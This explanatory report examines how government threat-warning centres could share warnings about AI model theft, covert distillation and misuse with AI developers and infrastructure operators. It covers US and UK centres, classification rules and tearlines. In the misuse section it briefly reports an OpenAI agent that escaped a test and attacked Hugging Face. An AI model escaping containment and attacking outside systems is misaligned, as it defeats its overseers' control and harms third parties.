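# Can interagency threat-warning centres share AI misuse and model-theft warnings with developers and operators?

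## What is a threat-warning centre, and what would it warn AI companies about?

A threat-warning centre is a standing body in which several government agencies, often together with companies, combine what they know about a danger and warn those at risk. These centres can share warnings about stolen, copied or misused AI models, but so far they cover only part of the problem. Covertly copying a model through its public interface leaves traces that officials can describe in an unclassified document, and three American agencies published one in September 2026. Warnings based on secret intelligence are much harder to share, such as those about a foreign spy agency preparing to break into an AI company or a group seeking help with a biological weapon. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that the United States still lacks a standing classified channel for the government and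 the leading AI companies to exchange such information.

Governments already run joint centres for terrorism and for cyber attacks, and have started to build them for AI. In October 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. It will draw on the AI Security Institute (a government body that studies advanced models), the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*. Its job is to separate real dangers from exaggerated ones and rank them, while ministers decide on the response. Such a ranking is too broad for a company that holds a valuable model, which needs to be warned when it is about to face a particular danger.

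### What counts as a warning

A threat warning is a message that tells a named recipient or group about a particular danger early enough for them to act on it. For example, if the FBI had told Google in June 2022 that one of its engineers was discussing a senior post at a Chinese technology company, that would have been a threat warning. This example is hypothetical but based on a real case described below. People often use the same term for four other kinds of message.

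An incident report comes after the event and usually goes from a company to an authority. For example, OpenAI called the FBI in autumn 2026 after its staff found a hidden recorder in a conference room. An indicator is a technical sign of hostile activity, such as a network address, a file fingerprint or a pattern of account behaviour, and an indicator feed is a steady supply of them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists useful signs for AI, including accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach maximum usage almost at once. A company can match its logs against such signs without learning who is behind the activity.

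A vulnerability notice describes a weakness, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. The AI equivalent of a software flaw is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and a notice might alert other developers to a new one. General guidance is broader still. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, announced that AI able to supercharge cyber attacks was months away from public release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*). The announcement was addressed to everybody and gave security teams no grounds to close any particular account, although newspapers called it a warning.

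The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing, which is continuous and runs in all directions, from incident reporting, which follows a defined event and is often required by law. The Forum argues that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum is an industry body representing companies that would bear those duties, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its argument is still plausible, because most of the early signs that make a good warning are too slight to meet any legal threshold for reporting.

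### The threats in view

The most serious loss would be theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the most advanced American models as vulnerable to theft by the Chinese state, and expects that it could take years just to develop the option of protecting some weights against state hackers. Protection is difficult because large numbers of people constantly use the models, and the developer has no reason to trust them. A Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters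 could not confirm its report.

Thieves may also be employees. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, he uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, not model weights. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. Google could hardly have learned of those discussions from its own network logs.

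In a more recent case, by contrast, an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about 28 September 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI staff found it two days later. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that the company called the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October, and that OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Investigators also found that a chatbot account associated with his spouse had submitted prompts about building and disguising such a device from 24 September onward. If they are right, whichever company ran the chatbot had evidence of the plan about four days before the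 recorder was in place.

Someone can copy a model without access to its weights through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. AI researchers routinely do this openly. It becomes malicious when somebody does it covertly and against the owner's terms. They send the model very large numbers of questions through accounts that hide who they are, then use the answers to train a rival. The organisers spread the questions over many accounts, cloud services and resellers so that no single company sees enough to be sure. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI describe this tactic in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

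Misuse means a person or group using a model to do serious harm. It excludes cases in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions, as an OpenAI agent did in summer 2026 when it escaped a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said in October 2026 that his service had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he gave the most weight to AI help with biological weapons, which he described as "not yet realised".

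Cyber and biological misuse pose different problems for a warning system. Hersman points out that cyber attacks are common and fairly predictable, and that organisations exist to share unclassified information about them. Biological cases are rare, so officials would have few past cases to check their judgement against. The relevant knowledge is also often highly classified, and government and industry have no established way to exchange it. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but concedes that it measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

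The remaining danger is an AI-assisted attack on a power company, bank or hospital. McCallum spoke of hackers attacking energy and water infrastructure and of a destructive cyber attack on a British energy generator, but he did not say that the attackers had used AI. Victims may not know whether AI was used, and those that do may not report it. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that in November 2026 the task force discussed how to encourage critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

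### Who sees what

The table shows who would notice each kind of attack first and what they would be missing. These are judgements based on how the attacks work and on the few public cases.

| Threat | Who is likely to see it first | What that party cannot see | Who could act on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by intrusion | An intelligence service watching the hackers; failing that, the developer or its cloud provider | The service cannot see which machines hold the weights. The companies cannot see who sent the intruders | The developer and its cloud provider |
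| Theft by an insider | The developer | The employee's outside jobs, foreign contacts and payments | The developer's security staff; police |
| Covert distillation | The developer or cloud provider that receives the questions | The share of the campaign that runs through other companies, and the model it feeds | Every developer, cloud provider and reseller on the route |
| Use of a model for cyber attacks | The developer, or the company offering its model | Whether the user has permission to test the target, and whether an attack follows | The developer; the intended victim; police |
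| Use of a model for biological or chemical weapons work | Police or an intelligence service watching a suspect, or a developer reviewing flagged prompts | The authorities cannot see the prompts. The developer cannot see the user's materials, skill or intent | Police; every developer the suspect might turn to |
| AI-assisted attack on an operator | The victim | Which model the attacker used, and who else is a target | Other operators; the developer of that model |

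In most rows, the party that notices first lacks the information to judge how serious the matter is. A developer that finds forty unusually busy accounts may have found a keen start-up or part of a distillation campaign, and it could tell the difference much sooner if it knew what rival developers and cloud companies were seeing. A detailed question about a virus looks the same whether a student or a terrorist typed it. Hersman says companies want real intelligence so that they can design safeguards without guessing, while agencies want prompt, consistent reports of suspicious behaviour so that they can spot patterns.

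A joint centre can also settle disagreements between agencies before it issues a warning, which MI5 gives as one purpose of its new body. Hersman uses a dispute from June 2026 to show what happens without a centre. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Hersman writes that the two sides had no shared set of facts to argue from and made up the rules as they went. She is arguing for a new centre and chose the example to support her case. It shows a government and a developer judging the same weakness differently, but they might not have reached the same decision even if they had agreed on the facts.

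Smaller arrangements can do some of this work. CSET mentions that Microsoft and OpenAI monitor attack activity together. Since March 2025, the companies in the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other. The Forum reports that the agreement has led to concrete security improvements, but doesn't list them. As of May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so its members could use it to pool what companies knew but not to learn what intelligence services knew. The OpenAI recorder case didn't need a centre, because the company could see the device and knew whom to call. A joint centre adds most when the evidence is classified or spread among rival companies, and least when one organisation already has it all.

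### Who receives a warning, and what they can do with it

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It has the widest choice of responses. It can close accounts, tighten the filters that block dangerous requests, isolate the storage that holds its weights, and replace passwords and digital keys so that stolen copies stop working. For suspected distillation, Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise providers to vary their answers or quietly route the suspect to a less capable model.

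A deployer is an organisation, such as a cloud provider or an application company, that offers a developer's model to users. Deployers often know things about a customer that the developer does not, including who pays the bill. They can suspend the customer and preserve the records, but they cannot retrain the model.

An operator runs infrastructure or essential services. It can patch vulnerable software, disconnect exposed equipment and switch to manual working, but it cannot control the attacker's AI account. US operators are used to dealing with CISA, the civilian agency that helps them defend their networks. The White House AI task force did not include CISA in November 2026, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with operators as a result. AI companies were not a designated critical infrastructure sector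 in August 2026. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report that month urging the designation, which would give them access to a range of federal services.

Developers and operators need different information about the same threat. Suppose an agency learns that a criminal group is using a commercial model to write attacks on the control software of water pumps. The developer needs account details or samples of the prompts. The water company needs to know which version of the software is at risk and what to do immediately. If both received the same bulletin, each would probably have to search for the part it needed.

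### Four tests of a warning

Whether a warning is any good depends on four things: whether it is timely, specific, lawful to share and usable by its recipient.

A warning is timely if it arrives while the recipient still has something to protect, and how long that lasts depends on the threat. A company can't undo the copying of its model weights, so a warning of an intrusion has to come before the transfer finishes. Distillation goes on for months, so even a late warning can let the company stop the rest of it. The September 2026 advisory dates the campaigns to late 2024 at the latest, nearly two years before it was published.

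A specific warning describes the danger closely enough for recipients to know that it concerns them and what to look for. The Five Eyes alert does not do this, but a description of suspicious account behaviour does it fairly well. The Forum cautions against sending everything available, because recipients then have to sift through material that lacks context or clear relevance.

Both agencies and developers must consider whether they can lawfully share a warning, but the law may be less clear for a developer that hands over a customer's prompts than for an agency that publishes a bulletin. American companies rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. In November 2026, CNA reported that the Act was due to expire the following month.

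A warning is usable if it reaches someone with the authority, staff and technical means to act on it. Even an accurate warning is of little use if the only employee cleared to read it is not allowed to tell the engineers who run the storage system.

A warning that does well on one of these tests may do worse on another. If an agency names the server that foreign hackers are using, the developer knows exactly what to search for, but the hackers may work out how the agency found them. Removing the name to protect the source may leave the developer with nothing to search for.

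## How are existing centres organised?

Warning centres come in five main types: intelligence centres that combine secret reports, police-led task forces, joint groups in which a government agency works with companies, industry bodies that serve one sector, and the regional centres of US states. The organisation that collected a piece of information usually keeps control of it, so what a centre can tell a company depends heavily on where the information came from. For example, an FBI officer who works alongside CIA officers in a joint centre can't pass a CIA report to a power company unless the CIA agrees.

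A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, divided the US government's response to serious cyber attacks among three bodies. An FBI-led task force pursues the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victim, and the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC) was to supply the intelligence. The government announced in August 2025 that it would dissolve CTIIC.

### Intelligence integration centres

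CTIIC was modelled on the older National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which opened in August 2004. The commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks had recommended a centre for joint planning and intelligence. NCTC's staff come from multiple departments and agencies, according to its *National Counterterrorism Center*. Congress placed NCTC inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *National Counterterrorism Center* section, the President appoints NCTC's director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the Director of National Intelligence on most matters.

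NCTC's main job is to analyse all the intelligence the government holds on terrorism, except what concerns only domestic terrorists. It also draws up counterterrorism plans but has no legal power to direct the resulting operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC)* (2018). An American who used a chatbot to plan a biological attack in the United States, with no foreign connection, would therefore fall outside its main mission. NCTC lists its readers as policymakers and officials in intelligence, policing, defence, homeland security and foreign affairs. The list does not include companies, so a warning for an AI developer would have to go through another agency, most likely the FBI.

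The center has had a difficult two years. Citing unnamed sources, Collins (2025) reported in *ODNI Planning Job Cuts at Intelligence Coordination Centers* that it had already lost jobs by September 2025 and expected to lose more. Its director, Joe Kent, resigned in March 2026 over the war with Iran, and an acting director took over, according to CBS News' *Trump aide Sebastian Gorka signals he's interested in top counterterrorism post*. In May, Intelligence Online's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard seeks fresh momentum from World Cup* (2026) described NCTC as "still reeling from a year of upheavals".

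CTIIC did similar work on cyber threats, with staff from across the intelligence agencies, but it also had a way to reach companies. One of its four offices handled partnerships, according to ODNI's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center*. Every month it brought together government experts to give classified briefings to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It also bought commercial threat intelligence under a single contract so that federal agencies didn't each have to pay for it. The Cipher Brief's *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security*, an opinion piece that opposed the closure, describes both programmes.

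Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, argued that CTIIC was redundant because the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' most authoritative joint assessments, already followed cyber threats. In its fact sheet on the changes, ODNI put the saving at about $10 million a year and promised to move the centre's core functions to the Council and another ODNI directorate, but didn't mention the briefings. Current and former officials criticised the decision in Government Executive (2025). Gabbard's argument is stronger for the analysis than for the briefings, because the Council writes mainly for policymakers, and a power company needs someone to brief it directly.

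Congress had never written CTIIC into law, so it had few ways to resist the closure. But a statute would have given only partial protection. Collins's sources pointed out that the government can't abolish ODNI's counterintelligence center without Congress but can still cripple it by removing its staff. Borrowed staff are especially easy to lose. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 officers on loan to ODNI were believed to have gone back to their home agencies.

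Jay Clayton took over ODNI in August 2026, when its authority was at "a historic low point" (Lillis, Holmes and colleagues, 2026, *Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*). He reportedly wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies (New York Times, cited in Palmer, 2026, *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*). In November he also became acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. He therefore has authority over both intelligence coordination and White House cyber policy, at least until the Senate confirms a permanent cyber director.

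### Police-led task forces

The National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force dates from a 2008 presidential directive. The FBI leads it, and more than thirty policing, intelligence and defence agencies send staff to work in the same place. These staff handle material classified up to Top Secret. The FBI and the agencies that send staff fund the task force from their own budgets.

The task force coordinates investigations and works out which agency should approach which victim. FBI agents telephone or visit the company, and the FBI publishes alerts with technical signs that other companies can look for. The FBI has agents in every part of the country, which gives police a way to deliver warnings that NCTC lacks. But investigators also have a reason to delay warnings. If they are watching a hacker's server to find out who runs it, warning one victim may prompt the hacker to abandon it before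 they finish.

Unlike the FBI-led task force, the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance has desks for companies. It is a non-profit organisation that started in Pittsburgh in 2002. Analysts from banks, retailers and technology companies work there beside police, including an FBI unit, on unclassified information. The Alliance has its own board and gets most of its money from members and partners. The FBI agent Keith Mularski worked from its building while he was undercover, until 2008, as the operator of DarkMarket, an online forum for selling stolen card details.

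Because analysts from different companies work in the same room, a bank analyst who finds a suspicious account can easily ask whether another company has seen the same email address. That kind of comparison would also help to expose distillation. However, the Alliance would be poorly suited to dealing with a foreign spy agency preparing to steal model weights, because it can't do much with secret intelligence and its members join to fight crime that costs them money.

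### Operational collaboration with companies

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is part of CISA, an agency in the Department of Homeland Security. CISA launched it in August 2021, after Congress told the agency to set up an office for joint cyber planning. Its founding companies included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to PubKGroup's *CISA Launches New Public-Private Defense Collaborative*. All three are now important AI deployers that sell access to advanced models.

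The government members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) include the Defense Department, US Cyber Command, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Defense Daily's *New CISA Collaborative Center Bonding, Easterly Says*. CISA hosts the group and pays its staff, while companies contribute their employees' time. CISA's *JCDC FAQs* states that membership is voluntary and does not affect a company's chances of winning federal contracts. Most exchanges are unclassified and take place in calls and shared chat channels.

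JCDC was supposed to do more than pass on information. At its launch, CSIAC, a Defense Department information service, said JCDC's purpose was to lead joint defence plans and carry them out with other agencies, states and companies. JCDC can persuade members to follow such a plan but can't order them to. GovCIO Media's *CISA Strengthens US Cyber Posture Through Global Partnerships* gives the number of partners as 150. That is too many for sensitive conversations, so CISA has to form smaller groups around particular problems.

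JCDC also depended on contractors. When a contract expired on 25 July 2025, the number of people from one firm supporting JCDC fell from more than 100 to 10, an unnamed person told Cybersecurity Dive. A second person confirmed a loss of more than 100. *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA was preparing to hire hundreds of people by June 2026, although that doesn't show how many will join JCDC.

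NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center serves a narrower group. NSA, which collects foreign electronic communications and protects sensitive government networks, opened the center in 2020 to work with companies that supply the military and with technology firms whose products they use. Companies can meet NSA analysts in unclassified space outside the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Defence contractors can also get free, NSA-funded services, such as a filter that blocks connections to known hostile websites. An AI developer with a defence contract could use those services, but a developer without one would have a weaker claim to them.

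The advantage is that the staff whom companies meet work for the agency that gathered the intelligence. NSA can approve the release of its own report without asking another department. According to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post report, NSA's director answers to both the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

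NSA officials had not decided what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in a planned reorganisation, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). The reorganisation was due to start in October 2026 and would create five mission centres, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's sources expected these to be fully working by January 2027 and said they would replace NSA's existing directorates, but the Washington Post's sources left open whether the mission centres and directorates would overlap.

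### Sector bodies

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, lets the companies in one sector exchange threat information. In 1998 President Clinton encouraged industries to set them up, and banks formed the financial one, FS-ISAC, the following year. FS-ISAC is a non-profit company that answers to a board drawn from its member firms, which pay fees according to their size. Members can report an attack without revealing their name to other members. FS-ISAC's staff turn reports into alerts and mark them under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share unclassified information.

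The electricity ISAC has closer ties to a regulator. It is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Power companies fund it through compulsory charges, and a federal commission approves the American part of its budget. NERC bars ISAC staff from sharing what they learn with its enforcement staff. Without that rule, a power company that reported a break-in might be giving evidence against itself. AI developers would have the same worry about a warning centre run by their regulator.

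The electricity ISAC also takes part in a programme that avoids some of the problems of secrecy. Participating companies install sensors at the edge of their networks that send traffic data to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where cleared analysts compare it with classified information and return unclassified findings. An AI company could in principle send account patterns to a similar laboratory, but prompts reveal far more about customers than network traffic does.

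The Department of Energy began piloting a more closely integrated body, the Energy Threat Analysis Center, in 2023. Analysts from the department, its national laboratories and energy companies examine the same threats together, at both classified and unclassified levels. The department leads it, with federal funding. An ISAC can send a bulletin to thousands of companies, but a working group like this has room for only a few energy firms, normally large ones. Smaller firms depend on what the group decides to release.

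In July 2026 CISA set up a wider framework called ANCHOR-CI. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes councils that represent individual sectors, deal with threats across several sectors, cover a region, or serve industries that don't fit the usual sectors. AI companies might qualify for the last type, because they had no designated sector of their own when the framework began. The framework runs for an initial two years, and its councils advise the government but don't operate a round-the-clock warning service. In February, before the framework was set up, companies didn't know whether it would give them the legal protection of the forum it replaces, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research group.

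Some large operators have formed their own group instead of waiting for the government. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy were among the companies that launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, links the launch to a loss of faith in federal help. Members can compare what they see and plan for a crisis together, but the alliance doesn't give them access to secret intelligence.

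### State fusion centres

After the September 2001 attacks, US states and large cities set up fusion centres to combine local police reports with federal intelligence. There are about eighty. State police or another state or local agency usually runs each centre under state law, with local money and federal grants. The Department of Homeland Security lends intelligence officers to many of them and provides computer terminals that carry information up to the Secret level. Some also host firefighters, public health staff or people from local industry.

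Fusion centres send bulletins to police, hospitals and utilities, and pass reports of suspicious activity to the FBI. Their local contacts are most useful for physical threats and for reaching small operators that have never dealt with the NSA. Their cyber skills vary, and few have had reason to learn how a frontier model works. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center covers San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. It could quickly reach local police about a threat to a building or an employee, but it would need federal help to trace a distillation campaign through foreign resellers.

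### The British arrangement

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) combines tasks that the United States divides between NSA and CISA. It has been part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, since it opened in 2016, and its chief executive answers to GCHQ's director. GCHQ can therefore collect secret intelligence, decide internally how much of its own intelligence it can safely disclose, and advise the company at risk. NCSC staff still have to protect GCHQ's sources, and they need permission to share material from allies or MI5.

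NCSC's public work is largely unclassified. It publishes advice and runs a free service that alerts organisations to signs of trouble on internet addresses they have registered with it. Taxpayers fund the centre. Through the Industry 100 scheme, companies also lend it employees, usually part-time, and continue to pay them. These secondees, who need security clearance, can tell officials whether a draft warning would make sense to an engineer, which is hard to judge from inside an intelligence agency.

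They can't take secrets back to their employers, though, and the scheme would be delicate for AI. An OpenAI employee on secondment might see evidence about Anthropic's weaknesses, and there are so few frontier developers that it would be hard to hide which one a report came from. A company may also hesitate to report an embarrassing break-in to part of a spy agency. CISA has an advantage there because it is civilian, but it has to ask NSA for much of the foreign intelligence.

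Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre resembles NCTC more closely. It opened in 2003 at MI5's headquarters, with staff from across government, the police and the intelligence agencies, and its head reports to the head of MI5. It works mostly with highly classified material. Its most visible product is the national terrorism threat level, which it sets without ministers' approval. The level indicates how likely an attack is but gives an individual company almost nothing to search for, so police and MI5's protective security advisers give businesses more specific advice. MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre would need similar intermediaries to reach a developer.

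### One intrusion, two routes

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, foreign hackers use an employee's stolen password to enter the office network of an Ohio power company and look for a way into the systems that control its substations.

Suppose NSA learns of the intrusion first, by intercepting the hackers' messages, and an NSA analyst writes a Top Secret report. In an integration centre such as CTIIC before its closure, analysts could compare it with CIA and FBI reports and notice that the same group had entered two other power companies. But they couldn't call the company in Ohio. Under the rule of originator control, NSA must first agree to any release, and it must remove details that would reveal the interception. The FBI may then delay the warning while it checks whether releasing it would damage an investigation. Then CISA or the FBI has to find the right person at the company.

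At the monthly classified briefings, a cleared manager from Ohio could hear more than NSA would put in an unclassified message. But a report that arrived the day after a briefing would wait several weeks for the next one, unless somebody called the company sooner. The manager also couldn't repeat the classified parts to uncleared engineers.

Suppose instead that the company's own security staff notice the log-in because the employee was on holiday. The report then has to wait for approval from the company's lawyers and managers, rather than an intelligence agency. They may worry about regulators, customers and the share price. Once they agree, the electricity ISAC can remove the company's name and send other power companies the hackers' network address, the time of the log-in and the method. It marks the alert AMBER, which lets recipients use it inside their own organisations and share it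 with clients who need it. If the ISAC wants to warn banks as well, it has to ask the company for permission again, which causes a second delay.

An alert can go out through the ISAC within a day if lawyers approve it quickly. But the power companies that receive it won't know who the hackers are or that they plan to reach the substations, and NSA may know both. The Ohio company may have logs that would help NSA identify more victims. AI developers would face the same two delays. A developer can share a suspicious account pattern with its rivals as soon as its lawyers approve, but it has to wait for an intelligence agency to tell it who is paying for the accounts.

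The table compares the types by their usual arrangements. Individual centres vary, especially among the states.

| Type | Who sits in the room | Who commands, and by what authority | Usual classification | Who pays | What leaves the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence integration: NCTC; CTIIC until its dissolution | Officers from many agencies | ODNI; statute for NCTC, presidential directive for CTIIC | Up to Top Secret | Federal government | Assessments for officials; CTIIC also briefed cleared operators |
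| Police-led: FBI-led task force | Police, intelligence and military staff | FBI; presidential directive | Up to Top Secret | Federal government | Calls and visits to victims, technical alerts |
| Police and companies: National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance | Company analysts and police | Its own board; agreements among members | Unclassified | Largely members and partners | Leads for police, alerts for members |
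| Operational collaboration: JCDC; NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Agency staff and invited companies | CISA or NSA; federal law, with voluntary membership | Mostly unclassified, some secret briefings | The host agency; companies give staff time | Indicators, joint advisories, defence plans |
| Sector ISACs: finance, electricity | Analysts who work for the sector | Member board for finance, NERC for electricity | Mostly unclassified | Member fees or industry charges | Alerts with sharing labels |
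| Energy Threat Analysis Center | Energy Department, laboratories, selected companies | Department of Energy | Both | Federal government | Joint analysis and advice for the sector |
| State fusion centres | State and local police, some federal officers | State or local agency; state law | Up to Secret | States, cities and federal grants | Local bulletins, reports to the FBI |
| Britain's NCSC | Government specialists and industry secondees | GCHQ | Top Secret inside, unclassified outside | Government; employers pay secondees | Public advice, direct alerts to organisations |
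| Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre | Staff from government, police and intelligence | Head of MI5 | Mostly Top Secret | Government | Assessments for officials, public threat level |

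## How is secret intelligence turned into a warning a company can use?

Government agencies can get a secret warning to a company either by rewriting the report so that people without security clearances may read it, or by clearing somebody at the company to hear more of the original. A rewritten report reaches the engineers who have to act, but it leaves out detail. A cleared person can hear the detail but can't repeat most of it to colleagues, and a new clearance usually takes months. In urgent cases, American intelligence agencies are supposed to answer a request for a shareable version within 24 hours, but a thief with a fast connection could copy a very large model in about half an hour.

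These are American rules, and other countries' procedures differ.

### Who controls the report

An agency first collects intelligence, for example by intercepting a message. An analyst then writes a report and marks it with a classification, such as Secret or Top Secret, and any limits on who may pass it on. ODNI's *ICD 710*, the directive on markings, directs analysts to decide these separately and to choose the lowest classification and the least restrictive limits that are appropriate. Analysts still have a reason to err towards secrecy, because marking a report too loosely could expose a source.

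Originator control is one of these limits, but it applies only to some secret reports. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, contains the main rules on classified information. The order normally lets an agency pass another agency's report to eligible people elsewhere without asking. The agency needs permission only if the originator has marked the report as requiring it, usually with ORCON.

Somebody then has to realise that a private company needs to know. An analyst who follows a foreign spy agency may not recognise the name of an AI company's storage system, or know that the files in it are model weights. The company can't ask the analyst about the report, because it doesn't know the report exists.

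Senior officials can get intelligence released when they decide it matters enough. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American leaders told allies what they knew of Russia's plans. They set guardrails for deciding whether and when to lower the classification of such intelligence, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence. But those decisions concerned a war and came from the top of the government. A warning about one engineer's password would depend on much more junior people noticing it and pressing for its release.

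### What the duty to warn covers

Under ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, a 2015 order also called Directive 191, an American intelligence agency must warn people in danger when it acquires credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The killing must be deliberate and aimed at a specific person or group. A serious injury is one that creates a substantial risk of death or causes serious, permanent disfigurement or impairment. The victim doesn't have to be American, and the target can be a place of business.

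Stealing a model does none of these things to anybody, so the duty doesn't arise, however valuable the model is. It would arise if the thieves planned to kidnap an engineer for his password, or to bomb a data centre while people were working there. Misuse could also trigger the duty. If a terrorist group planned to make a pathogen with a model's help and release it in a particular stadium, the agency would have to warn the people responsible for the stadium, but the directive wouldn't require it to tell the company whose model the group was using.

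An agency can waive the duty to warn even when lives are at risk. One senior officer confirms that the information is credible and specific, and a different senior officer should decide on any waiver. The agency can waive the duty if, for example, the victim already knows of the threat, the victim is a terrorist or drug trafficker, or a warning would unduly endanger intelligence sources, methods or operations. If no such reason applies, the agency should resolve doubts in favour of warning. It consults the FBI about how to reach a victim in the United States, and it can deliver the message anonymously if that is the only way to protect the source. When there is no time to consult, it can warn the victim first and notify the FBI or CIA within five days. It must record its reasons whenever it decides not to warn.

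The blog emptywheel pointed out the gap in a 2015 post titled *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* Congress has since added to the duty, but only for threats to people. A section of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* cites lethal plots by Iran against former American officials. According to PolicyRisk's summary of that law, *Title 50, §3374*, the head of an agency that gives such a warning must immediately tell the FBI's director, who has to record it. ODNI's *ICD 190* does count malicious cyber activity with significant consequences as critical information, but that directive is about alerting the government's own leaders and doesn't entitle a company to a warning.

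The closest equivalent for a cyber attack is in the White House's *Executive Order 13636* (2013), which directs the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to make sure officials produce timely, unclassified reports of cyber threats that identify a specific target. The Justice and Homeland Security departments must rapidly deliver each report to that target and track what happens to the report. The target can be any organisation, so a frontier developer qualifies even though AI isn't a designated critical infrastructure sector.

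Like the duty to warn, the order sets no deadline for a warning, and nobody can sue the government for failing to send one. The order also covers only cyber threats. If an employee planned to walk out with the weights on a hard drive, officials could reasonably disagree about whether the order applied. It is also doubtful whether the order covers distillation, because the people doing it use accounts the company opened for them.

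### Rewriting the report

Sanitisation means rewriting a secret report so that it no longer reveals how the agency obtained the information. The writer has to consider who else could have known each detail. If only two foreign officers knew the exact hour of an operation, they would realise from seeing it in print that somebody had read their messages, so the writer might put "within days" instead. The address of a server used by hackers is easier to release if a commercial security company has already published it, because the hackers can't tell which source the agency used.

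The usual product is a tearline, the part of an intelligence report written for release at a lower classification than the rest. The name comes from the line on paper reports where the reader could tear off the shareable part. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Directive 209) has governed tearlines since 2012. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' index still listed it and the directive on the duty to warn.

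Originator control (ORCON) is less of an obstacle under Directive 209, because an agency that puts this marking on a report containing threat information must normally send out a tearline with it. The exceptions include the President's daily brief and finished assessments that combine several kinds of intelligence. Agencies should write tearlines for the widest possible readership, and those about threats inside the United States can go to organisations outside the federal government. If an unevaluated threat report names a specific American person, target or method of attack, the tearline must be unclassified and must describe the source's credibility as "potentially credible" or "undetermined".

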